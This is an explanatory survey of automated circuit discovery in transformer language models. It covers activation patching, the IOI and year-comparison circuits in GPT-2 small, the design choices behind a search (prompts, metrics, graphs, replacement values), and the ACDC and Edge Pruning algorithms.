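# Automated circuit discovery in language models: methods, costs and whether people can check the results

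## What a circuit is and how researchers find one by hand

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets its millions or billions of internal numbers automatically, and the finished network comes with no description of how those numbers combine to produce a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by examining the internal parts of trained networks. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence.

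Researchers found the first such circuits in language models by hand. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) dates the shift to studying whole circuits to 2022. Before then, most work examined particular neurons or features rather than the whole path from input to output. Algorithms have done the slowest part of the search since 2023, and language models began writing the explanations too in 2025. Both developments build on the manual studies, using the same terms and test cases, and have some of the same problems.

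### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. The layers do the computing, and at any depth in the model the stream is the sum of the token's first vector and everything the layers so far have added.

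GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a "query" at the position it writes to and a "key" at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head "attends" to that key's position, meaning the more weight it gives that position. The head then collects a "value" from each position in proportion to these weights and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately, transforming what it reads there and adding the result back at the same position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next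 token.

Because every part adds its output to the same running sum, the input to each part includes the output of every earlier part. A head in layer 9 therefore has a direct connection to a head in layer 2, whatever the layers between them do. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node's input. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of the nodes and edges claimed to be responsible for one behaviour.

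### Activation patching

The graph shows which parts of the model could influence which others. To learn which parts matter for a behaviour, researchers intervene while the model runs. In the basic technique, activation patching, they replace an internal value with the value it had in another run and measure how the output changes.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the standard example. The prompt opens with "When John and Mary went to the store" and continues with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The right next word is "John", the indirect object; "Mary" is the subject. This is the clean prompt. A corrupted prompt matches it in everything except what produces the behaviour: here, "Anna" replaces the second "Mary", so that John and Mary become equally good answers. The measure is the logit difference, the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". With invented numbers, one patch goes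 like this:

1. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt. "John" scores 16.0 and "Mary" 12.5, a logit difference of 3.5.
2. The researcher runs it on the corrupted prompt and saves the output of every head. Both names score 14.0, so the difference is 0.
3. The researcher runs the clean prompt again, but overwrites the output of a single head at the last position with the saved one. The model recomputes everything downstream. "John" now scores 15.6 and "Mary" 12.8, a difference of 2.8.

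The patch removed a fifth of the effect (0.7 of 3.5), so the head carried information that differs between the two prompts and that the answer depends on. Repeating the third step for each of the 144 heads shows which ones contribute to the behaviour.

The patch can also go from the clean run into the corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this "denoising", which shows what restores the behaviour, and calls patching from the corrupted run into the clean one "noising", which shows what breaks it. The two can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right name, noising one of them doesn't break the behaviour, but denoising one of them restores it.

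### The IOI circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to explain IOI in GPT-2 small from input to output. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, using names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from short lists of common words. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. The team chose IOI largely because it looked tractable. In a companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, they called this "streetlight interpretability" and conceded that studying IOI probably gives little evidence of how easy other behaviours are to interpret.

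Ordinary patching measures a part's total effect, which includes both its direct contribution to the answer and the changes it causes in later parts. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to isolate the direct effect. They change one head's output, hold every other head at its original value, and record what a chosen destination would then receive. In a final run, they change only that destination, using the recorded value. They applied this method starting at the logits and working backwards.

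Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logit difference. Three of them raised it. These three placed, on average, 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and a separate test on their weights showed that they copy names in general: the name that went in was among the five top-scoring tokens that came out more than 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head. The team named them Name Mover Heads. Next they asked which heads shape the Name Movers' queries, and found four in layers 7 and 8. Patching those four made the Name Movers attend more to the subject, so their normal effect is to keep attention off it (hence "S-Inhibition", with S for subject). One more step back led to the heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, here in the order in which information flows, with each head written as layer and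 number:

| Class | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "Mary" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "Mary", attend to the first and record where it stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same job by way of the information left at "went" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry this to the last position and turn the Name Movers away from "Mary" |
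| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "John" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "John" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly idle; replace the Name Movers if those stop working |

Put as a procedure, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left.

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on information about which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in outputs from prompts where one signal was original and the other random or reversed. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × *P* + 0.99 × *T*. *P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. *T* is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for a random one. The position signal therefore affects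 the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal.

Two of the classes surprised Wang and colleagues. The Negative Name Movers behave almost exactly like Name Movers, but they make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to. The team speculated, but did not test, that this hedging spares the model large penalties when it is wrong. Such heads are easy to miss, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference as a measure partly because it can reveal them. The team found the Backup Name Movers through ablation, which means removing a part's contribution by replacing its value with zero, an average or the value from another prompt. When they ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They suspected that dropout, which randomly disables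 parts of a network during training, had caused this redundancy, but they did not establish the cause.

Ablation proved easy to get wrong. The team first replaced each head's output with its average over IOI prompts, and ablating the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads seemed to do very little. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average output still indicated that a name was repeated. The team then switched to averages over prompts with three unrelated names.

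### How well the IOI circuit held up

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of a circuit, and later work has used versions of them. In these tests, *F* is the average logit difference, *M* is the full model and *C* is the circuit with everything outside it ablated.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. The model's score, *F(M)*, was 3.56 and the circuit's score, *F(C)*, was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a model might contain two duplicate mechanisms, either of which is enough, and a circuit with only one of them would still look perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to match even after any set of heads *K* is removed from both. Minimality requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some situation in which removing it makes a real difference.

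The circuit passed the minimality test, though for some heads the difference was as small as 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were mixed. Tests on random sets of heads and whole classes of heads found no large mismatch. But a greedy search, which built up the set *K* head by head to make the mismatch as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 26 heads therefore do not account for everything the model does on the IOI task. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, which makes it more faithful than the 26-head version, but random knockouts were enough to show that it was incomplete.

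The team also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into prompts where Mary was the right answer, and the share of prompts on which the wrong name scored higher than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of the already repeated name had no such effect. They admitted that a person could have come up with these prompts without knowing the circuit.

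They also said that they had not studied the MLP layers, although ablating all but the first left the model unable to do the task, and that they could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. One of the authors later ran a stricter check, which also scrambled the connections between heads that the circuit diagram leaves out. About half of the logit difference survived, with very wide variation between prompts, according to the comments on the companion post.

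Averages also hid failures on particular names. The 2024 post *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* tested GPT-2 small on all 9 million prompts that one set of the original templates and word lists can produce. The model does not perform the task for a noticeable fraction of names, including Lisa. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI in GPT-2 small as its test case, in part because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong.

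### A second circuit, and a common procedure

The IOI study left the MLP layers unexplained. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found a circuit in the same model that uses MLP layers to compare years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on endings above 32. For corrupted prompts, the researchers changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost any ending valid. Using path patching, they traced the circuit back from the logits to MLP layers 8 to 11, and from there to a few heads in layers 5 to 9 that bring the start year to the final position. With the rest of the model running on corrupted prompts, this circuit kept 89.5% of the original performance. The circuit also activates when a prompt gives the year in which something ended and asks when it started, and the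 model wrongly favours later years. The researchers only partly explained how the MLP layers make the comparison.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that these studies and several others had followed the same procedure, and wrote it down as three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out and a metric that measures it.
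2. Choose how finely to divide the model (whole heads and MLP layers, single neurons, separate token positions), which fixes the computational graph.
3. Patch the graph again and again, removing every node and edge that turns out not to matter.

Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC. This step was time-consuming and the most mechanical, because it repeats the same operations for each edge: overwrite a value, run the model and compare the metric. At the resolution they used, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, of which the human-made IOI circuit contains 1,041. The first two steps require deciding what is worth explaining. Interpreting the parts that remain after the third step requires hypotheses, and Conmy and colleagues left that to people. In the course notes Atkinson and Prakash (2024), *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson credits the influence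 of Conmy and colleagues' paper more to this framing than to the algorithm. The framing also led to human-made circuits being used as the standard for judging algorithms, a use that Conmy and colleagues treated with caution.

### By hand on a large model

Also in 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the manual approach on Chinchilla. The model has 70 billion parameters, some 600 times as many as GPT-2 small, and 5,120 attention heads. The researchers gave it multiple-choice questions and studied only how it gets from the content of the right answer to its letter, A, B, C or D.

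The first stage went smoothly. Because the logits are built from a sum, one run of the model gives the direct contribution of every head and MLP layer. 32 heads and 13 MLP layers made up 80% of the total positive contribution, and patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The researchers then sorted the heads into four rough groups based on their attention patterns. The most interesting were the "Correct Letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit.

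The team found it harder to explain what those heads respond to. Their best guess was a feature like "Nth item in a list". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, a compressed version of the heads built on that idea recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the heads must also depend on the particular letters. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The researchers also could not satisfactorily explain why the two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They traced a few connections further back but did not find most of the circuit before the final stage.

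The model's size therefore did not make the measurements much harder. The effort went into classifying heads, guessing what they did and designing altered prompts to test each guess. The result was a partial account of the last stage of one narrow skill. Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work "very labor intensive" and urged others to automate as much of it as possible without giving up faithfulness and completeness.

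## Choosing the behaviour, the prompts, the graph and the replacement values

Before running an algorithm such as ACDC, an analyst must choose a behaviour, a set of prompts, a metric, a graph, and the values that replace whatever the algorithm removes. These choices determine what the search can find, even when they look like technical details. Poor choices have hidden important attention heads, and in one case a mismatched choice made working algorithms appear to fail.

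### Behaviour and prompts

Conmy and colleagues advise choosing a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one draws on several circuits, which are harder to interpret together. In each of their test cases on language models, the model predicts one next token. Besides IOI and the comparison of years, the cases include naming the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function (the "docstring" task) and finishing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

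The corrupted prompt then determines which aspect of the behaviour patching can detect. If a part's output is the same on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Values from a run on "The Louvre is in" reveal the parts that deal with the landmark, while values from an Italian version of the sentence reveal the parts that track the language. The guide also lists corruptions for IOI, shown here for the running example, "John and Mary … Mary", where the answer is "John":

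| Change | Corrupted prompt | What patching can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New names, same pattern | Alice and Bob … Bob | Where the model represents which names occur |
| The other name becomes the subject | John and Mary … John | Both the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Names trade places, so the answer's position stays the same | Mary and John … John | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
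| No name repeats | John and Mary … Anna | Parts that respond to the repetition |
| Three unrelated names | Alice and Bob … Carol | All the parts relevant to the task |

All of these keep the same sentence template. If the template changed too, a position that held a name in one prompt might hold a verb in the other, and the patch would carry grammatical differences as well as the difference in names. For this reason, Wang and colleagues computed their average values separately for each template.

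The choice of which name to change has a large effect on the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replacing the second mention of the subject with the other name missed most of the Name Mover Heads, while changing the two names in the opening clause revealed all three with almost every technique tested. It is worth trying several corruptions, because an analyst who tried only the first would have had no sign that any heads were missing.

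Adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens removes the need for a second prompt, but it also disturbs the mechanism under study. After the names were swapped, the Name Movers kept their usual attention pattern with the roles of the two names reversed, but after noise was added, they split their attention almost evenly between the names (0.26 to 0.21). With noise, one of the Duplicate Token Heads also appeared to harm performance. The same study therefore recommends swapping tokens wherever possible and using noise only when no comparable token exists or the tokens do not line up.

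Outside the standard test cases, such problems are common. A swap needs a replacement with the same number of tokens and a known alternative answer. Even the year-comparison task does not transfer to the larger model Llama-3-8B, because that model's tokenizer doesn't fit the set-up. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found several reasonable corrupted prompts for a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns, each of which would bring out different parts of the model, so they used averages over four types of prompt instead. Open-ended behaviour, such as giving advice, is harder still, because many answers are acceptable, no single token shows whether the behaviour occurred, and it is rarely clear what edit would remove the behaviour and change nothing else.

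Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to find circuits without prompt pairs. They give the model several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions shared by the gradients (the sensitivities of the model's error to its internal weights). On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method's ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. The search uses no corrupted prompts, but the team still scored its rankings by patching in corrupted values. The software *CircuitKIT* (2026) turns a user's own dataset into a discovery task without custom code, though the analyst still has to decide what the dataset should contrast.

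### The metric

Three metrics are in common use. Write ℓ(*t*) for the logit of token *t*, and *p*(*t*) for its probability, which is exp ℓ(*t*) divided by the sum of exp ℓ over the whole vocabulary. For the running example:

- Logit difference = ℓ(John) − ℓ(Mary)
- Probability difference = *p*(John) − *p*(Mary)
- KL divergence = Σ *P*(*t*) ln [*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)], summed over all tokens, where *P* is the full model's distribution and *Q* is the altered model's

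For the comparison of years, the probability difference is the total probability of all valid endings minus that of all invalid ones.

A small invented case shows how the metrics can disagree. Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, "John", "Mary" and "them", and that the analyst removes one of two heads:

| | Logits (John, Mary, them) | Logit difference | Probability difference | KL divergence |
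|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3, 0, 2 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Without a head that raises every name by 2 | 1, −2, 2 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Without a head that lowers "John" by 1 | 4, 0, 2 | 4.0 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

Removing the first head leaves the logit difference unchanged, although "them" is now the most likely word. Whether that is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. It isn't one if the question is how the model chooses between the two names, because this head favours names in general. Removing the second head improves both difference scores but moves the output away from the model's normal behaviour, which the KL divergence measures.

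Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer because a probability, unlike a logit, can't fall below zero. In the experiments in *Towards Best Practices*, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 after corruption, so restoring a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected. Head 11.10, one of the two Negative Name Movers, lowered it by only 0.022 and went undetected.

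*How to use and interpret activation patching* prefers the logit difference to other metrics, partly because the contributions of different heads to it roughly add up. It warns, however, that the logit difference can also rise when a patch merely damages the model. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong name, so a patch that pushes all the model's predictions closer together will look like an improvement. The individual logits show whether this has happened.

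Conmy and colleagues, by contrast, prefer KL divergence for automated search. An algorithm that maximises the logit difference will discard parts of the model that work against the correct answer. Some of their small IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, against about 4 for the full model, so they did not describe the model accurately. KL divergence penalises deviations from the model's output in either direction and needs no list of right and wrong answers. It did not fully solve the problem of negative heads, because ACDC found them only when the team let it keep many more edges, including edges to heads outside the known circuit. The two recommendations are compatible, since a narrow score helps a person measuring one head at a time, but an optimiser will exploit whatever that score leaves out.

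### The graph

The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests starting with coarse units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and then refining. Most automated work uses attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and many studies give each head separate inputs for its query, key and value. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads act on the Name Movers by changing their queries, so a graph with one input per head would show that these heads are connected but not that the connection runs through the queries.

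The edge count of GPT-2 small follows from this design. Number the layers, or blocks, *b* = 0 to 11.

1. Before block *b* there are 1 + 13*b* sources: the token vectors that enter the model, plus 13 nodes (12 heads and an MLP layer) from each earlier block. Each of the block's 12 heads reads them through three inputs, which makes 36 × (1 + 13*b*) edges. Over all 12 blocks this comes to 31,320.
2. The MLP layer reads the same sources and the 12 heads of its own block, or 13 + 13*b* edges. Over all blocks this comes to 1,014.
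3. The output reads from all 157 sources.

The total is 32,491. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports the same figure from both this formula and the software. Conmy and colleagues give 32,923, which is 432 more, or three for each of the 144 heads. Their graph presumably also counts the links between each head and its own three inputs. With a single input per head, the total would fall to 11,611.

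Finer graphs can show more detail. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on single neurons in a tiny model whose workings they knew, it returned only neurons that the model used. But finer graphs have many more nodes, and a neuron in a real language model is often no easier to interpret than a head. Researchers have therefore built graphs from learned features instead, which a later section covers.

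### Token positions

Most automated methods use the standard graph, which merges token positions, so an edge is in the circuit at every position or at none. Wang and colleagues instead treated a head at each position as a separate node. Merging positions loses information about heads that do different jobs at different positions. In the docstring circuit, one head performs two functions at two positions, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC's output cannot separate them. They merged the positions to save computing time on long prompts.

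Merging positions also distorts the ranking of edges. If an edge scores +10 at one position and −10 at another, the sum is 0 and the edge looks useless. An edge that scores 1 at each of 15 positions totals 15, and outranks an edge that scores 10 at the one position where the important step happens. Haklay and colleagues tested for both effects, cancellation and overestimation, on IOI in GPT-2 small by comparing the top 1% of edges under different ways of combining scores. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the list and overestimation changed 17.5%. Repeating the same method on different samples of prompts changed less than 4%.

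Their alternative scores every position separately and adds edges that run between positions. A head at a given position is linked to its own query and to the keys and values at that position and every earlier one. The method calculates what the head would output if one of these inputs came from the corrupted run, then uses gradients to estimate the effect on the metric. On the comparison of years, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than merged ones and were about as faithful. Part of this gain comes from how edges are counted, since a merged circuit has to include each of its edges at every position.

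Treating positions separately is useful only if position 5, for example, has the same role in every prompt. To handle prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues introduced schemas, which divide each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled "subject", and the method adds up the scores within each span. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply the schemas. Without further guidance, it put all four digits of the start year into one span, although the task depends on the last two. When the team also marked which tokens most affected the target model's answer, Claude split the year as a human expert had, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas. The spans must still occur in the same order in every prompt, which excludes much ordinary text.

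### Replacement values

The last choice is what should replace a removed part's output. Zero is the simplest option, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is arbitrary and that later parts may rely on the output's usual average. They got noisy results when they used zeros. Using the average instead removes the information that varies between prompts and keeps what is constant. Resampling uses the output from a corrupted prompt, so the replacement is a value the model actually produced.

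Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, following an argument that zeros and averages both push the model outside its normal range. For example, if a head always outputs either +1 or −1, its average is 0, a value that later parts of the model have never received from it. Results on the docstring task supported resampling. At the same setting, zeros produced a circuit with 177 edges and a KL divergence of 3.35, compared with 98 edges and 0.67 for resampled values.

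The ACDC paper's experiments on compiled models seemed to favour zeros instead. These models were built with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One of the two programs computes the share of characters so far that are "x" (for a, x, b, x it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5), and the other reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros as the replacement values and did poorly with resampled values.

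Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the discrepancy in the "x" program to the answer key. One edge in the key carries only information about each token's position. This is the same for every prompt, so resampling changes nothing and the algorithm discards the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge is necessary under that method, which is the one the key was based on. When Miller and colleagues scored the results against the edges needed under resampling, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered both programs' circuits perfectly. The case is therefore weak evidence for zeros as a general method, but it shows that the replacement value is part of the definition of the task.

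The same holds for IOI. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and averages if it should include only the choice between names. Using zeros, however, risks abnormal behaviour.

Resampling reduces that risk but does not remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's normal values fill a disc of radius *r*, and a patch takes the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*). Both points are normal, but the result, (*r*, *r*), lies outside the disc, about 1.4*r* from the centre. A circuit search does something similar whenever it adds outputs from clean and corrupted runs. The departure is harmless if it does not affect later parts of the model, but it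 can mislead if it activates a normally idle pathway, because the output may then seem to confirm the analyst's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes another option, "optimal ablation", which uses the replacement value that distorts the model least.

Researchers have not settled on a standard method. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies, including those on IOI, the comparison of years and ACDC, and found that no two used exactly the same method. Such differences can change a circuit's faithfulness score, and Mahale found that they can also change the circuit itself.

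## Finding a circuit by removing connections or learning which to keep

After settling the behaviour, prompts, metric, graph and replacement values, the analyst still has to decide which edges belong in the circuit. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small allow 2^32,491 combinations, far too many to try. Most search methods run the model with some edges carrying corrupted values and compare its output with the intact model's, but they differ in how they choose which edges to cut. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time, learned masks adjust all of them together, and a method from 2026 trains a second network to make the cuts.

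### ACDC step by step

ACDC is short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. Write *G* for the full graph and *H* for the circuit as it stands partway through the search. To run *H*, ACDC gives the model the clean prompt, but every edge outside *H* carries its value from the corrupted prompt. *D(H)* is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of *H*, averaged over the prompts. The analyst also picks a threshold, τ. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues then runs as follows:

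1. Start with *H* equal to *G*, so that *D(H)* is 0.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes that feed it.
3. Take the next node in the list and go through the edges that enter it.
4. Cut one of these edges on trial, run the model and calculate the new divergence.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
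6. When no nodes are left, return *H*.

The search works backwards from the output, as people do when they find circuits by hand. This order also removes dead branches. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, cutting its incoming edges doesn't change the output, so the search removes them too.

Take a tiny model with two heads, A and B, and five edges. The input feeds both heads and also reaches the output directly, and each head feeds the output. Suppose that A and B both supply the right name, and that either is enough. With τ = 0.10 and invented divergences, a run looks like this:

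| Edge on trial | Divergence before | Divergence after | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Cut |
| A → output | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Keep |
| Input → output | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Cut |
| Input → B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 | Cut |
| Input → A | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.88 | Keep |

The result is the path from the input through A to the output. Suppose instead that the algorithm tries A's edge to the output before B's. With B's edge still in place, cutting A's raises the divergence by only 0.03, so the algorithm removes it. Cutting B's edge as well raises the divergence to 0.90, so the algorithm keeps that edge and ends with the path through B. The two circuits have no edge in common, although the model, prompts and threshold were the same in both runs. Neither circuit shows that the model has two heads that can do the task.

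Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this structure, and ACDC found only one of the two inputs. The order in which ACDC tried heads also mattered on a real task. By default, it tries higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones within a layer, but the opposite order gave better circuits on the induction task (the one about "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs").

The threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total damage. In the table, cuts that add 0.02 and 0.05 to the circuit's distance from the model leave it 0.07 away. In a large graph, a thousand cuts that add 0.001 each could leave it 1.0 away, even though every cut is below the threshold.

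### Testing ACDC against known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five behaviours whose circuits were already known: IOI, comparing years, the docstring task and the two compiled programs. They compared it with two older methods, which they adapted for the purpose.

Head importance scoring comes from work by Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) on how many attention heads a model can lose. It gives each part a score and keeps the *k* highest. In the adapted version, the score of a part *C* is the average over the prompts of

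|(*C*(*x*) − *C*(*x′*)) · ∂*F*/∂*C*(*x*)|

where *C*(*x*) and *C*(*x′*) are the part's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∂*F*/∂*C*(*x*) is the gradient of the metric, meaning how fast it changes as the part's output changes. The score is therefore an estimate of what patching would do, made without patching anything.

Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, learns a mask, a set of numbers that control how much of each part stays on. They used it to find a small subnetwork from which a simple classifier could still read linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier, trained the mask to minimise KL divergence, and gave switched-off parts corrupted values instead of zeros. Both older methods select nodes, so their circuits include every edge between the nodes they keep.

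The team treated the human-made circuits as the answer key. For each setting of a method, they calculated the share of the key's edges that it kept and the share of all other edges that it wrongly kept. Plotting one against the other over all settings gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for guessing. These are the areas on the three language tasks, with corrupted values as replacements:

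| Task | What the search minimised or maximised | ACDC | Head importance | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Comparison of years | KL divergence | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Comparison of years | Probability difference | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

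With KL divergence, ACDC came first on all three tasks. With the tasks' own metrics, it came last on two of them, and on the comparison of years it did slightly worse than guessing. The replacement values mattered as much. When the team used zeros as the replacement values and kept KL divergence, ACDC's area on IOI dropped from 0.87 to 0.54, and subnetwork probing's area on the comparison of years dropped from 0.81 to 0.16. Conmy and colleagues concluded that ACDC is not robust and that no method was best in every setting.

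The best-known ACDC result comes from the task of comparing years. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and people had already found all 68. They covered all five types of component in the circuit people had found, but that circuit has 262 edges in the team's encoding, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it. The run also used the probability difference, the metric that did badly over the full range of thresholds. ACDC can be very precise at a well-chosen threshold, but an analyst studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to help choose one.

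The IOI results follow the same pattern. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. These nine were enough to do the task on the one sentence template tested. ACDC omitted the Negative Name Movers at this threshold and included them only at about 0.004, where the circuit had 443 edges and also contained extra heads. No threshold recovered them when the search maximised the logit difference.

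On the docstring task, ACDC improved on the human work by showing what head 1.0 connects to. The original researchers had added this head later to improve performance, without knowing where it fitted. ACDC's 34-edge circuit included head 1.0 but missed head 1.2, which the researchers considered helpful but not essential. Larger ACDC circuits did include head 1.2.

These comparisons are only as reliable as the human-found circuits used as the answer key. When Conmy and colleagues ran the human-found IOI circuit, its output had a KL divergence of 0.44 from the full model's, and its logit difference was 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. An algorithm that found a better circuit would score worse for differing from the key. For induction, the team therefore used no answer key and instead plotted KL divergence against the number of edges, in a two-layer model with 305 edges and no MLP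 layers. Above 20 edges, ACDC did slightly better than the other two methods.

ACDC has also helped with a behaviour that nobody had mapped. In 2023, Mathwin and colleagues used it on prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small completes with "he". They kept several token positions separate, and in the resulting circuit much of the information about the name passed through the layer 7 MLP at the word "is". They checked this by looking at the attention patterns in ordinary runs of the model and by patching the pathway separately.

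### Learning a mask over the edges

ACDC tests each edge while holding the others fixed. Methods that learn a mask adjust all the edges at once by gradient descent, which makes small, repeated corrections and is also used to train language models. These methods change only the mask and leave the model's weights fixed.

The best-known version is Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, developed at Princeton. It assigns a number *z* between 0 and 1 to each edge. If *y* is the value the edge carries on the clean prompt and *ỹ* its value on the corrupted prompt, the receiving node gets

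*z* · *y* + (1 − *z*) · *ỹ*

from that edge. At *z* = 1 the edge is intact, and at *z* = 0 it is cut in the same sense as in ACDC. With *y* = 2, *ỹ* = −1 and *z* = 0.7, the node receives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. Because a small change in *z* makes a small change in the output, the optimiser can work out which way to move every *z* at the same time.

Left to minimise KL divergence alone, it would keep every edge at 1. Edge Pruning therefore adds a penalty,

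λ₁(*t* − *s*) + λ₂(*t* − *s*)²

where *s* is the share of edges currently removed and *t* is a target. On GPT-2 small, the target rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps, so the pressure to remove edges builds up gradually. The optimiser also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep *s* close to the target. A second mask, with one number per node, lets the method drop all of a node's outgoing edges together. Without it, training had trouble reaching small circuits.

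Each edge must be either in or out of the final circuit, so its mask must end up as 0 or 1. During training, each mask value *z* is drawn at random from a distribution that the optimiser shifts up or down. The draws range from −0.1 to 1.1, and clipping them to between 0 and 1 sets many to exactly 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues then round the rest, choosing the cut-off so that the share of edges kept matches the average mask value. The cut-off usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

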